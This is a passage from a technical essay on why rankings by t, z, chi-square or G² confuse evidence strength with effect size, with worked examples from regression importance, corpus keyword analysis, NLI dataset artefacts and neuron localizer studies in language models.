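Only t differs between predictors, so sorting by its absolute value ranks them by how much R² the model would lose without each one. A predictor with a close substitute gets a low t because the substitute provides most of the same information. A lender can use this ranking to decide which question to drop from the application form, but not to find out how much the predicted outcome changes with income.

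The formula can also be used to calculate the effect size from t. If a variable has a t of 5 in a model with an R² of 0.4 and 990 residual degrees of freedom, removing it lowers R² by 0.015. With 100 times as much data, t would be about 50, but removing the variable would still lower R² by 0.015.

By default, caret rescales its importance scores so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 100. The t values 50, 25 and 5 become 100, 44 and 0, and so do 500, 250 and 50, so the rescaled scores hide the growth of t with n. They also hide how strong the evidence is for each predictor. If the largest t in a model is only 0.5, that predictor still scores 100. The weakest predictor scores 0 even if its t is 50, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it is useless.

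Categorical variables cause another problem, because caret reports one t value for each coefficient. A variable for five regions has four coefficients, each comparing one region with a baseline that the analyst or the software chose. Choosing a different baseline changes the t values, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

caret can also score each predictor on its own, without fitting a full model. R Documentation's *filterVarImp* describes this filter, which uses AUROC when the outcome is a category, and either t or the R² of a smooth curve when it is a number. If no data are missing, every predictor has the same n, and sorting by this t gives the same order as sorting by the strength of the correlation.

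### A test statistic that measures size

Some test statistics are effect sizes. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) presents a test for networks with a single hidden layer. Its statistic is the squared slope of the network's prediction with respect to one variable, averaged over all cases. If the variable has no effect, the slope is zero everywhere.

To test whether the statistic is significant, Horel and Giesecke multiply it by a factor that grows with the sample, (n/log n) raised to the power (d + 1)/(2d + 1), where d is the number of variables. With 8 variables and 100,000 cases, this factor is about 120. It is the same for every variable, and they leave it out when they rank the variables. More data therefore makes the ranking more accurate without favouring any variable. They advise testing for significance first, then comparing the significant variables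 by the size of the statistic.

Horel and Giesecke tried the test on simulated data in which eight variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, determined the outcome by a known formula plus a little noise. The true values in the table follow from that formula. The last column gives the increase in the network's squared error when they left a variable out and refitted the network.

| Variable | Term in the formula | True average squared slope | Estimate | Error increase without it |
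|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁² | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.089 |
| X₂, X₃ | X₂X₃ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.112 |
| X₄ | cos(X₄) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.021 |
| X₅, X₆ | exp(X₅X₆) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.130 |
| X₇ | 0.1X₇ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0035 |
| X₈ | none | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |

The estimates are close to the truth, but the last two columns rank the variables differently. X₁ is first by a wide margin on slope but only fifth on error. Its curve is steep near −1 and 1, so small changes there move the prediction a lot, but X₁² accounts for less of the variation in the outcome than the two products do. Both columns measure effect size, so an analyst has to decide which kind of effect matters.

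Horel and Giesecke also ran ordinary t-tests in a linear regression on 250 such datasets. X₇ was significant in every dataset, but each of the first six variables was significant in only 5% to 10% of them, hardly more often than the useless X₈, at 4%. The best-fitting straight line through a symmetrical curve such as X₁² is flat, however much data the analyst collects. Sorting by t would therefore put X₇ first, although it is the weakest of the seven real variables. Sorting by the coefficients would have the same problem, because the linear model causes it.

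When Horel and Giesecke applied their test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, 64 of the 68 variables were significant, so the test alone ruled out only four. But the statistic ranged from 1.64 for the last sale price to less than 0.0001 for those four. Because it squares the slopes, it exaggerates differences between variables. Land area scored 29 times as high as the house's floor area, but its typical slope was only about 5 times as steep. They had put all the variables on a common scale before fitting. Otherwise, the slopes would have depended on whether the data gave areas in square feet or acres.

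### Significant variables that predict little

Governments and the World Bank have used statistical models of civil war to guide policy. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared each variable's statistical significance with its predictive power in two of the most influential models. They found that the usual focus on significance can distort our view of what matters most to the onset of conflict, and that years of significant results had given little accurate guidance about where wars would start.

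Later calculations suggest that the models had some predictive power. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, fitted each model to three quarters of its data and tested it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until every quarter had been used as the test. The average AUROC was 0.81 for the model by Collier and Hoeffler and 0.74 for the one by Fearon and Laitin. But a model with an AUROC of 0.74 still gives poor warnings of a rare event. If a war begins in one of every 60 country-years, and the model's scores for country-years with and without a war starting follow normal curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of the peaceful country-years would catch about 36% of the wars, with about 17 false alarms for each. Kindel's figures describe whole models, so they neither support nor contradict what Ward and colleagues found about individual variables.

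In genetics, studies of the whole genome had similarly found many significant variants but few useful predictions for patients. In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (*PNAS*, 2015), Lo and colleagues try to explain this, arguing that significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the data. A variant with a d of 0.05, as in the shop example, would be highly significant in a study of 100,000 patients and 100,000 healthy people, but would hardly help anyone tell the two groups apart.

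Lo and colleagues also show that a strong predictor can fail to be significant. Suppose a disease strikes people who have exactly one of two genetic variants, and half the population has each variant independently. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so no sample size would make either one reliably significant, but together they predict it perfectly. On a long-studied breast cancer dataset, a method not designed around significance cut the classification error from 30% to 8%. This result compares whole methods on one dataset, so dropping significance as the criterion may account for only part of the improvement.

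Correlation between predictors can also hide their predictive power. In *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach*, which analyses biomedical pain data, regressions often had no significant coefficients but still predicted with moderate accuracy. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns against concluding that muscle strength is a better predictor of longevity than muscle size, or a stronger cause of it, just because strength is significant and size is not in a model that includes both.

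### Harrell's ranking by chi-square

The biostatistician Frank Harrell has long criticised selecting variables by p-value, but he ranks predictors by a test statistic in *Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, a chapter of his course notes. For each predictor, he computes a partial chi-square, which measures how much worse the model fits without any of that predictor's terms. He then subtracts the number of coefficients those terms use, because a useless predictor with four coefficients gets a chi-square of about 4 by chance. Since all of a predictor's terms are tested together, a categorical variable such as region gets a single score, whichever region is the baseline.

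All the predictors in a model have the same n, so this order is close to the order by explained variation, and the subtraction matters less as the sample grows. The chi-square still grows with n, so analysts can't use it to compare studies of different sizes. In his notes, Harrell also divides it by the chi-square of the whole model, which removes most of that dependence. His software, described in R-universe's *Package 'rms'*, can plot either version, as well as p-values or partial R².

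Harrell's main concern is that the order is uncertain. In one of his examples, with 60 cases, the outcome depends equally on two predictors, but the first appears to account for 77% of the explained variation and the second for 51% (these shares need not add up to 100%). Harrell calculates 95% intervals with the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the data with replacement and refits the model to each. The intervals are 31% to 90% for the first predictor and 32% to 90% for the second, so the data provide no good basis for ranking either one first.

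Another example has 300 cases and twelve predictors with true coefficients of 1 through 12. In a code comment on RDocumentation, Harrell imagines a researcher tempted to emphasize whichever predictor scores highest. The code refits the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples, ranks the predictors each time, and reports an interval for each predictor's rank. The spread of the data implies a standard error of about 1.8 for each coefficient, so the predictor with a coefficient of 11 will outrank the one with 12 about 35% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 5,300 cases.

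Harrell therefore isn't confusing significance with size. He uses the statistic where n is constant, and the intervals show how uncertain the ranking may be. But bootstrapping wouldn't fix a badly chosen score such as the forest's z, because the interval would be for a quantity that still depends on the number of trees.

### Measures that fit

The natural measure of how much a model needs an input variable for accurate predictions is the unscaled increase in the model's error without that variable. Shuffling the variable's values, as in permutation importance, shows how much the existing model relies on it. The analyst can also remove the variable and refit, to see how well a new model could predict without it. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, describes both methods.

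The analyst can calculate a confidence interval by treating the cases as the sample. Suppose the lender has 2,000 loans that were not used to train the model. Shuffling income turns 9% of the predictions from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. The standard error of that fall is about 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 7.5. Using more loans would narrow the interval, but adding more trees to the model would not. The interval describes only this fitted model. To learn about the fitting procedure, the analyst must also refit the model on resampled data.

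An average predictive comparison measures how far a model's prediction moves when one input changes. The analyst changes that input by a stated amount in every case, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the change in the prediction. For example, an extra €10,000 of income might lower the predicted chance of default by an average of two percentage points. To compare inputs with different units, Harrell recommends in his notes moving each from its 25th to its 75th percentile. Positive and negative changes can cancel, as they would for X₁ in the simulation by Horel and Giesecke, so a ranking should use the average absolute change. Refitting the model to bootstrap samples gives an uncertainty interval for the average. The comparison describes only the model, and giving an applicant €10,000 might have a different effect on the real chance of default.

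Shapley-based importance, a method from game theory, divides the credit for a model's performance among its inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each improves the model, and averages each input's improvement over every possible order. Suppose a lender has two identical records of income, either of which alone gives an R² of 0.30. Removing one leaves R² unchanged because the other remains, so both appear useless. The Shapley method gives each record 0.15, because a record adds 0.30 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. This divides the credit more fairly, but it is a poor guide to which record the lender could stop collecting. These shares need bootstrap intervals too, especially when two inputs are nearly identical, because a slightly different sample could shift credit from one to the other.

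## What goes wrong when words are ranked by z-score?

Every input variable in a lender's model has the same number of cases, but in a large body of text one word may appear a million times and another ten. These differences in sample size can determine how the words rank.

Suppose an analyst has a set of film reviews, half positive and half negative, and wants to know which words go with which label. If a word appears n times and a share p̂ of those appearances are in positive reviews, its z-score is

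z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected if the word had nothing to do with the label, here 0.5. A word seen 10,000 times, 52% of them in positive reviews, scores 4.0. A word seen 25 times with 80% in positive reviews scores 3.0. The common word ranks first, although it leans towards positive reviews by two percentage points and the rare word by 30. Noise in the rare word's estimate doesn't excuse this order. Its 95% interval runs from 59% to 93%, so even the bottom of that range is well above the common word's 51% to 53%. Sparse features that rarely fire can lose out in the same way.

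### Words that give away the label

Researchers use such z-scores to look for dataset artefacts, which are patterns that let a model guess the right label without doing the task. A well-known example is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Crowd workers read one sentence and wrote three more: one that follows from it (entailment), one that contradicts it (contradiction), and one that could be true or false (neutral). A model has to choose the right label for each pair. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a simple classifier that read only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The workers' choice of words had revealed the labels. For example, "nobody" appears almost exclusively in contradictions.

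Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of p̂ to the label's overall share. When the labels are balanced, this gives the same order as p̂. It measures effect size, but it is unreliable for rare words, because a word that appears only once has a p̂ of 100% for whichever label it came with. Analysts therefore excluded words below an arbitrary minimum count.

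In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used the z-score instead. They assumed that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. For example, "amazing" can be sarcastic in a review. They therefore counted a word as an artefact if its p̂ was significantly above p₀, which is one third in SNLI.

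Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the cutoff at a z of about 5. A word that appears 100 times passes only if at least 57% of its appearances share a label, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, 35.7% is enough. The test found many more artefacts than a ranking by mutual information would suggest. The highest-scoring words were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. They note that high-scoring words are often very frequent and deviate only slightly from chance. When they ran the test on 24% of the dataset, far fewer words were significant, although the same workers had written the sentences in the same way.

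Gardner and colleagues' model of how artefacts arise includes a better measure of effect size than the z-score. Suppose there are two balanced labels, and a writer discards a fraction r of the examples that would pair a word with one of them. The share of the word's remaining examples that have the other label then rises from a half to 1/(2 − r). For the film reviews, a share of 52% means r is 8%, and a share of 80% means r is 75%. Gardner and colleagues test whether r is zero, but they don't rank words by it.

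### Does a model rely on high-scoring words?

Gardner and colleagues tested whether trained models had learned from these words. They used one model trained on SNLI and another trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset of the same kind. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, leaving out words that appeared fewer than 20 times. They gave each model one word at a time, with the other sentence blank, and recorded the probability it assigned to the label. On SNLI, the probability was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points in the same direction.

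The models had therefore learned something from the high-scoring words as a group. But the experiment didn't test whether z ranks individual words by how much a model relies on them. The top 50 can include both common words that are weakly associated with a label and words like "nobody" that are very strongly associated with one. Gardner and colleagues didn't separate these two kinds of words or try the words with the highest p̂. They also warn that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence. They used single words because automatically swapping words within sentences would have produced mostly nonsense.

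There is some reason to expect z to predict a model's reliance on very rare words better than p̂ does, because a model, like an analyst, has little evidence about a word it has seen twice. Gardner and colleagues think the effect was weaker on RTE because RTE has about a hundredth as much data. But if a model chooses between two labels using only a common word with a p̂ of 52%, it will be right 52% of the time on examples containing that word, however high the word's z is.

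Earlier researchers had found that models generalise better when trained on the SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a previous model. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in these examples than in a random sample of the same size, so sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. However, selecting ambiguous examples weakened both strong and slight correlations, so it's unclear whether the slight ones had done any harm.

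### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

Two replies dispute the assumption that every correlation between a word and a label is a flaw. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviews made of a subject, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" will both correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. With enough reviews, both words would have high z-scores, although only "amazing" affects the label.

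A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "isn't delicious" and half say "is disappointing". Each of these words appears equally often under both labels, so its expected z is zero no matter how much data there is. Yet changing "is" to "isn't" reverses every review. Eisenstein points out that such perfect balance is extremely rare, so nearly every word will correlate with the label at least slightly. An analyst has to understand the task to tell which of those correlations are a threat.

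Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to using such tests to guide data cleaning. Their example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative texts, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn. Balancing can also remove useful knowledge, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

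Gardner and colleagues partly anticipate this. In a second dataset, where the task is to decide which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, they accept that some strong correlations reflect grammar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, a 2022 follow-up, argues that in language tasks the label really does depend on correlated words more often than not. A high z-score is therefore good evidence that a dataset isn't balanced, but a poor reason to remove a word.

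### The dispute over keywords

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have argued about a similar ranking for more than a decade. They look for keywords, which are words unusually frequent in one collection, or corpus, compared with another. The standard score is the log-likelihood statistic,

G² = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E),

which compares the observed counts, O, with the counts expected if the word were equally common in both corpora, E. In large samples it is roughly z squared, so doubling both corpora doubles it. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, reviewed 47 keyword studies and found that about 80% relied on this test for their ranking.

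Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, argued that linguists define keywords by a difference in frequency but then rank them by how strong the evidence for that difference is. They compared 96 million words from three British newspapers in 1993 with 156 million from 2005. The table lists some words that were more frequent in 1993. The last column converts their percentages to log ratio, the base-2 logarithm of one frequency divided by the other.

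| Word | Rank by G² | G² | Percentage difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 32,366 | 9.7% | 0.13 |
| of | 5 | 20,935 | 11.8% | 0.16 |
| Serb | 33 | 6,966 | 1,497% | 4.00 |
| British | 34 | 6,732 | 47% | 0.55 |
| Delors | 100 | 3,193 | 5,386% | 5.78 |
| Papandreou | 761 | 678 | 5,341% | 5.77 |

"Serb" and "British" are next to each other when ranked by G², although "Serb" was 16 times as frequent in 1993 and "British" about one and a half times. Of the 4,356 significant keywords, the top 100 by G² and the top 100 by percentage difference had only three in common. In a smaller comparison with 317 keywords, the two top-100 lists shared 38. Random orderings would share about two words in the first case and 32 in the second, so the rankings agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

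The linguist Andrew Hardie introduced log ratio for the same reason in *Log Ratio*, a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. Each extra point means the ratio of the two frequencies doubles. Log ratio and percentage difference always rank words in the same order, because both depend only on that ratio.

These measures favour rare words. A word missing from the reference corpus has an infinite ratio, so Gabrielatos and Marchi replace the zero with 10⁻¹⁹, which ranks every such word above all the words that appear in both corpora. They also require significance at the 0.01 level, but when the corpora are the same size, a word passes with five uses in one and none in the other. In the online discussion *Effect size measures for Keyword analysis*, Anthony (2022), who develops the popular keyword program AntConc, called the substitution "very problematic" and complained that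 the measure ranks extreme outliers highly.

Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, shows both problems in the academic section of the Brown corpus of American English. Thousands of words appear only in that section and tie for first place on a pure measure of association, including "brucellosis" and "gyro-stabilized". Ranking by G² puts "of", "is" and "the" near the top. It also puts "staining" and "bronchial" in the top 50, although all 37 uses of "staining" come from a single text, as do all 29 uses of "bronchial". Log ratio would also have this last problem, which comes from treating words as independent when they cluster in texts.

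Sönning's invented example shows how much the clustering can matter. Ten texts in one corpus use a word 130 times in all, and ten texts in the other use it 22 times. The p-value is below 10⁻¹⁶ if every word counts as an independent observation, but 0.022 with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which counts each text as one observation and compares the texts by rank. Sönning then compared 32 measures on about 280 million words of academic writing and fiction by how well each picked out verbs from an established academic list. The results further supported the Wilcoxon test and measures of how many texts use a word.

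The Wilcoxon test is a significance test, but its success doesn't support ranking by significance, because its sample size is the number of texts, which is the same for every word. Apart from an adjustment for ties, it ranks words by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random text from one corpus uses the word more than a random text from the other. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.80.

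In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert proposes a compromise: calculate a confidence interval for each word's log ratio, widened to allow for the number of words tested, and rank the words by whichever end is closer to zero. If the interval includes zero, the word scores zero. Suppose the two words from the film reviews came from positive and negative corpora of equal size. With ordinary 95% intervals, the rare word would score 0.54 and the common one 0.06. Widening the intervals to allow for 28,000 words would reduce both scores to zero. Rare words can still rank highly, but only if the evidence for a large ratio is strong.

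### Log-odds with a prior

Political scientists faced the same choice when they compared the language of parties. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) analysed US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference between their shares of each party's speech put "to" at the top for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Deleting common words such as "to" doesn't help much, because it also deletes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Ranking by the ratio of the odds favoured rare words instead. Republicans' odds of using "baby" or "babies" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

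Their best-known solution adds imaginary speech to each party's total before comparing them. For each word, the log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a)/(n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a)/(n₂ + A − y₂ − a)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two parties' counts of the word, n₁ and n₂ are their total words, a is the imaginary count of the word, and A is the imaginary total. Statisticians call these imaginary counts a Dirichlet prior. Monroe and colleagues made a proportional to the word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics, and set A at 500 words per party per day. The prior pulls each word's δ towards zero, a form of shrinkage, and pulls hardest on words with few real uses compared with their imaginary ones.

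They then divide δ by its standard error, approximately √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)), and rank words by the resulting z, so even with the prior, the ranking isn't by effect size. Suppose the parties speak equally often. One says a common word 10,000 times and the other says it 9,000 times, with an imaginary count of 5,000 for each party. The first says a rare word 30 times and the second says it 5 times, with an imaginary count of 5 for each.

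| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio without the prior | 1.11 | 6.0 |
| z without the prior | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Odds ratio with the prior | 1.07 | 3.5 |
| z with the prior | 5.9 | 3.5 |

The prior narrows the gap in z, but the common word still ranks first. In the Senate speeches, this narrowing was enough to replace "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20 with words such as "infant" and "brutal". The new list looks more sensible, and Monroe and colleagues judge their methods mainly by how sensible the lists look.

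Monroe and colleagues also offer a version that ranks words by size. It uses a Laplace prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero, and sorts the remaining words by δ itself. The top Republican words include "kill" and "baby", and the top Democratic ones "women" and "right". On speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, it found only a few very slight differences. This version takes much more computation, and they recommend it mainly for selecting words.

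### Comparing language models by their phrases

Researchers now use the Dirichlet method on text written by language models. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compares five models across 145,090 texts. For each model, it compares the frequency of every two-word phrase with its frequency in the other models' texts, then sorts the phrases by z-score. GLM-4's top phrases include "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", and Gemma's include "you're just" and "stop trying". These are recognisable styles, but the z-scores don't show whether GLM-4 uses "resonates deeply" twice as often as the other models or a hundred times as often. Adding a column of log ratios would show this. The top phrases for gpt-oss, such as "merkle root", partly reflect the topics it wrote about.

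Other studies use the z-score to compare prompts. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines how a model's feedback on an essay changes when the prompt describes the student differently. It keeps words that are used at least 30 times and have a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. It does not adjust the z-score cutoff for the number of words tested.

*InsideOut* (2025), which compares interview scripts that models wrote for different cultures, ranks words by z, but its formula has a separate problem. It compares a word's count in one culture's scripts with its count in all the others, without dividing by the size of each corpus. If the other scripts contain nine times as much text, a word used 200 times in the first culture and 900 times in the rest is twice as frequent in the first. Yet its z is about −19. A word used once in the first and nine times in the rest is equally frequent in both, but it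 ranks higher because its z is about −2. Dividing each count by its corpus size before taking the logarithm would fix this.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) and *DLM-SWAI* (2026) score tokens by how typical they are of a desired kind of text, then use the scores to steer a model's output towards it. Both divide each token's log-odds by its standard error to get a z-score, because raw log-odds are unstable for rare tokens. But the z-score then determines how strongly each token is pushed, and four times as much sample text would roughly double every score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would correct that, but common tokens would still get a bigger push than rare ones with the same log-odds. Shrinking the log-odds of rare tokens would reduce the noise without inflating the scores of common ones.

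### Choosing a score for words

A z-score or G² works as a cutoff for finding reliable differences if the analyst corrects for the number of words tested and treats each text as one observation. Log ratio is easier to interpret when describing large differences, and Evert's conservative version keeps chance results off the top of the list. The analyst should also report how often each word occurs, because a rare word can have a large ratio.

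Neither kind of score measures how much harm a word does to a model. To measure that, the analyst has to change the text and see whether the model's answer changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two such tests. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as "pizza" in Eisenstein's example. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label.

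The total harm also depends on how often the word occurs. Suppose one word appears in 10% of inputs and causes an error in 1% of those, while another appears in 0.1% of inputs and causes an error in half of them. The common word causes one error per 1,000 inputs and the rare word one per 2,000. A developer who wants fewer errors overall should start with the common word, but one who worries about the people affected by the rare word may reasonably start there.

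## Do test statistics find the neurons and sparse features that matter?

A neuron has an activation at every token, whereas one word may be a thousand times as common as another. A comparison of two sets of texts therefore normally has the same number of observations for every neuron, and sorting by t gives nearly the same order as sorting by effect size. Rankings of neurons by t can still be wrong, mostly for reasons unrelated to sample size. Sparse features are easier to rank badly because they are inactive on most tokens.

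### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a localizer, which compares brain activity during two tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest. The person reads sentences and lists of invented words, and researchers look for regions that respond more to the sentences. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted this method in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They recorded each unit's activation in a language model on sentences and on lists of invented words, ran Welch's t-test on every unit, and kept the units with the highest t, typically the top 1%. Ablating these units harmed performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units. Han, Andreas and colleagues note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) that the method gave mixed results for reasoning.

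A unit in these studies is one of the numbers in a layer's output. Every unit's score comes from the same texts, so if the two conditions have the same number of texts, the top 1% of units by Welch's t are also the top 1% by d.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the method to find units for 67 rules of English grammar in seven models. For each rule they had 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They ignored the sign of each activation and kept the 1% of units with the highest Welch's t for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. When they split the pairs into two halves and repeated the selection on each, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the rule, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

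Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb ("the keys are") and determiner-noun ("these keys"), also shared units. Their overlap was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other rules. But agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers swapped a noun or verb for an unrelated one, which leaves the grammar intact. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to odd sentences in general.

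To test whether the models needed these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them on half the pairs and ablated them on the other half. They measured accuracy as how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units ablated | Replaced with | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
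| 0.5% | zero | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1% | zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 1% | average | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 5% | zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |

Ablating the selected units always did more damage than ablating random ones, but the size of the difference depended on the ablation method. Replacing activations with an average instead of zero made ablating random units far more damaging and cut the difference by about two thirds. This change probably came mostly from GPT-2 and Gemma, because the average was almost zero in the other five models, making the two methods nearly identical there.

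Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma but by 0.8 in DeepSeek. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistent a rule's list of units was and how much damage ablating those units did.

### What can mislead when every unit has the same n

The choice of standard deviation can change which units rank highly. Welch's test treats the two sentences in a pair as unrelated, although they may differ by a single word. A paired test uses the difference within each pair, and its t is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a unit's activations on the two sentences. Suppose two units have a d of 0.1 on 500 pairs, so Welch's t is 1.6 for both. If r is 0.2 for the first and 0.98 for the second, their paired t values are 1.8 and 11.2. The second unit responds consistently to the grammatical error, but Welch's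 test misses this because the unit's activation varies so much from one pair to the next. The paired test is therefore better for finding units that respond to the error.

A high t or d can also belong to a small raw effect, as at the courier company. This is why the AFNI developers Gang Chen, Paul Taylor and Robert Cox urged brain imaging researchers in 2017 to publish the estimated effects beside the t values. In a language model, two units with the same t may differ a hundredfold in how far their activations move. Later layers receive the raw activations, so the larger movement could matter more. But a later layer may also multiply a large activation by a tiny weight, so ranking by the raw difference can mislead too.

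Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found outlier neurons instead of a language network. Outlier neurons can have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer, and rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues expect a method based on activation differences to pick these neurons because their activations are large in general. Setting them to zero would then damage the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

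This objection would be serious if neurons were ranked by the raw difference, but it is weaker against t, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by 20 and leaves t unchanged. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested for the problem by taking only grammatical sentences and randomly labelling half of them ungrammatical. If outliers always rose to the top, they would have appeared in the lists from both halves of the data, but the lists shared 1.03% of their units, about what chance would give.

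The objection to the ablation is harder to dismiss. An outlier can differ between sentences and non-words for a trivial reason, such as the model splitting invented words into more tokens. Even a few such outliers in the top 1% could cause most of the damage when set to zero. Comparing the selected units with random units that have similarly large activations would test this.

### The units at the bottom of the list

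Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried the method on more complex abilities in eleven language models and five vision-language models. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph. For mathematics, they compared 100 additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that used numbers up to 20. They then set 1% of the units to zero and gave the models multiple-choice tests.

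Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating random units or the "bottom" units, which Jamaa and colleagues describe as the least activated. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating the top or random units. Ablating the top units for mathematics also harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than ablating the top units for theory of mind did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may not find units that cause the behaviour.

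Their description of the bottom units is misleading, though. They sorted the units by t with its sign, so the bottom 1% have the most negative values and respond more strongly to the control condition, which for mathematics means the easy sums. It is therefore less surprising that ablating these units hurt performance on MATH, since a unit that responds more to small numbers may well be useful for arithmetic. A unit that responds equally to both conditions has a t near zero and falls in the middle of the list, so units from there would have been a better control.

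The theory-of-mind list is also likely to be noisy. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units (about 131,000 in total), the top 1% contains about 1,300 units even if none responds to the contrast. With ten stories per condition and normally distributed activations, those 1,300 would all have a d above 1.14 by chance. A unit with a true d of 0.5 would exceed that cutoff only about 10% of the time. With 100 sums per condition, the cutoff falls to 0.33.

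Noise can't explain everything, because the mathematics list did no better on its own tests. The contrast itself may be flawed, since the hard sums have longer numbers than the easy ones and a unit that only responds to three-digit numbers would rank highly. Han and colleagues had more success choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain, such as social reasoning, and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

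Every unit had the same sample size, and the top units had the largest standardised differences in the sample, so none of these failures comes from mistaking significance for effect size.

### A case where neurons have different sample sizes

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used a test in which n does vary from neuron to neuron. They gave Llama 3 unfinished sentences and listed the 5% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to predicting the next word. For each type of next word (noun, verb, adjective or adverb), they counted how often each neuron made the list and kept the 100 most frequent neurons in each layer. They then used a chi-square test to compare each neuron's counts with the proportions in the dataset, and dropped any neuron with a p-value of 0.05 or more.

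A neuron's total count is its sample size, n. If the percentages stay the same, chi-square grows in proportion to n. The table shows two hypothetical neurons, assuming the four kinds of word are equally common. The last column is Cohen's w, an effect size equal to √(chi-square/n).

| Times on the list | Before nouns | Before verbs | Before adjectives | Before adverbs | Chi-square | p-value | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
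| 20,000 | 26% | 24% | 25% | 25% | 16 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 34% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

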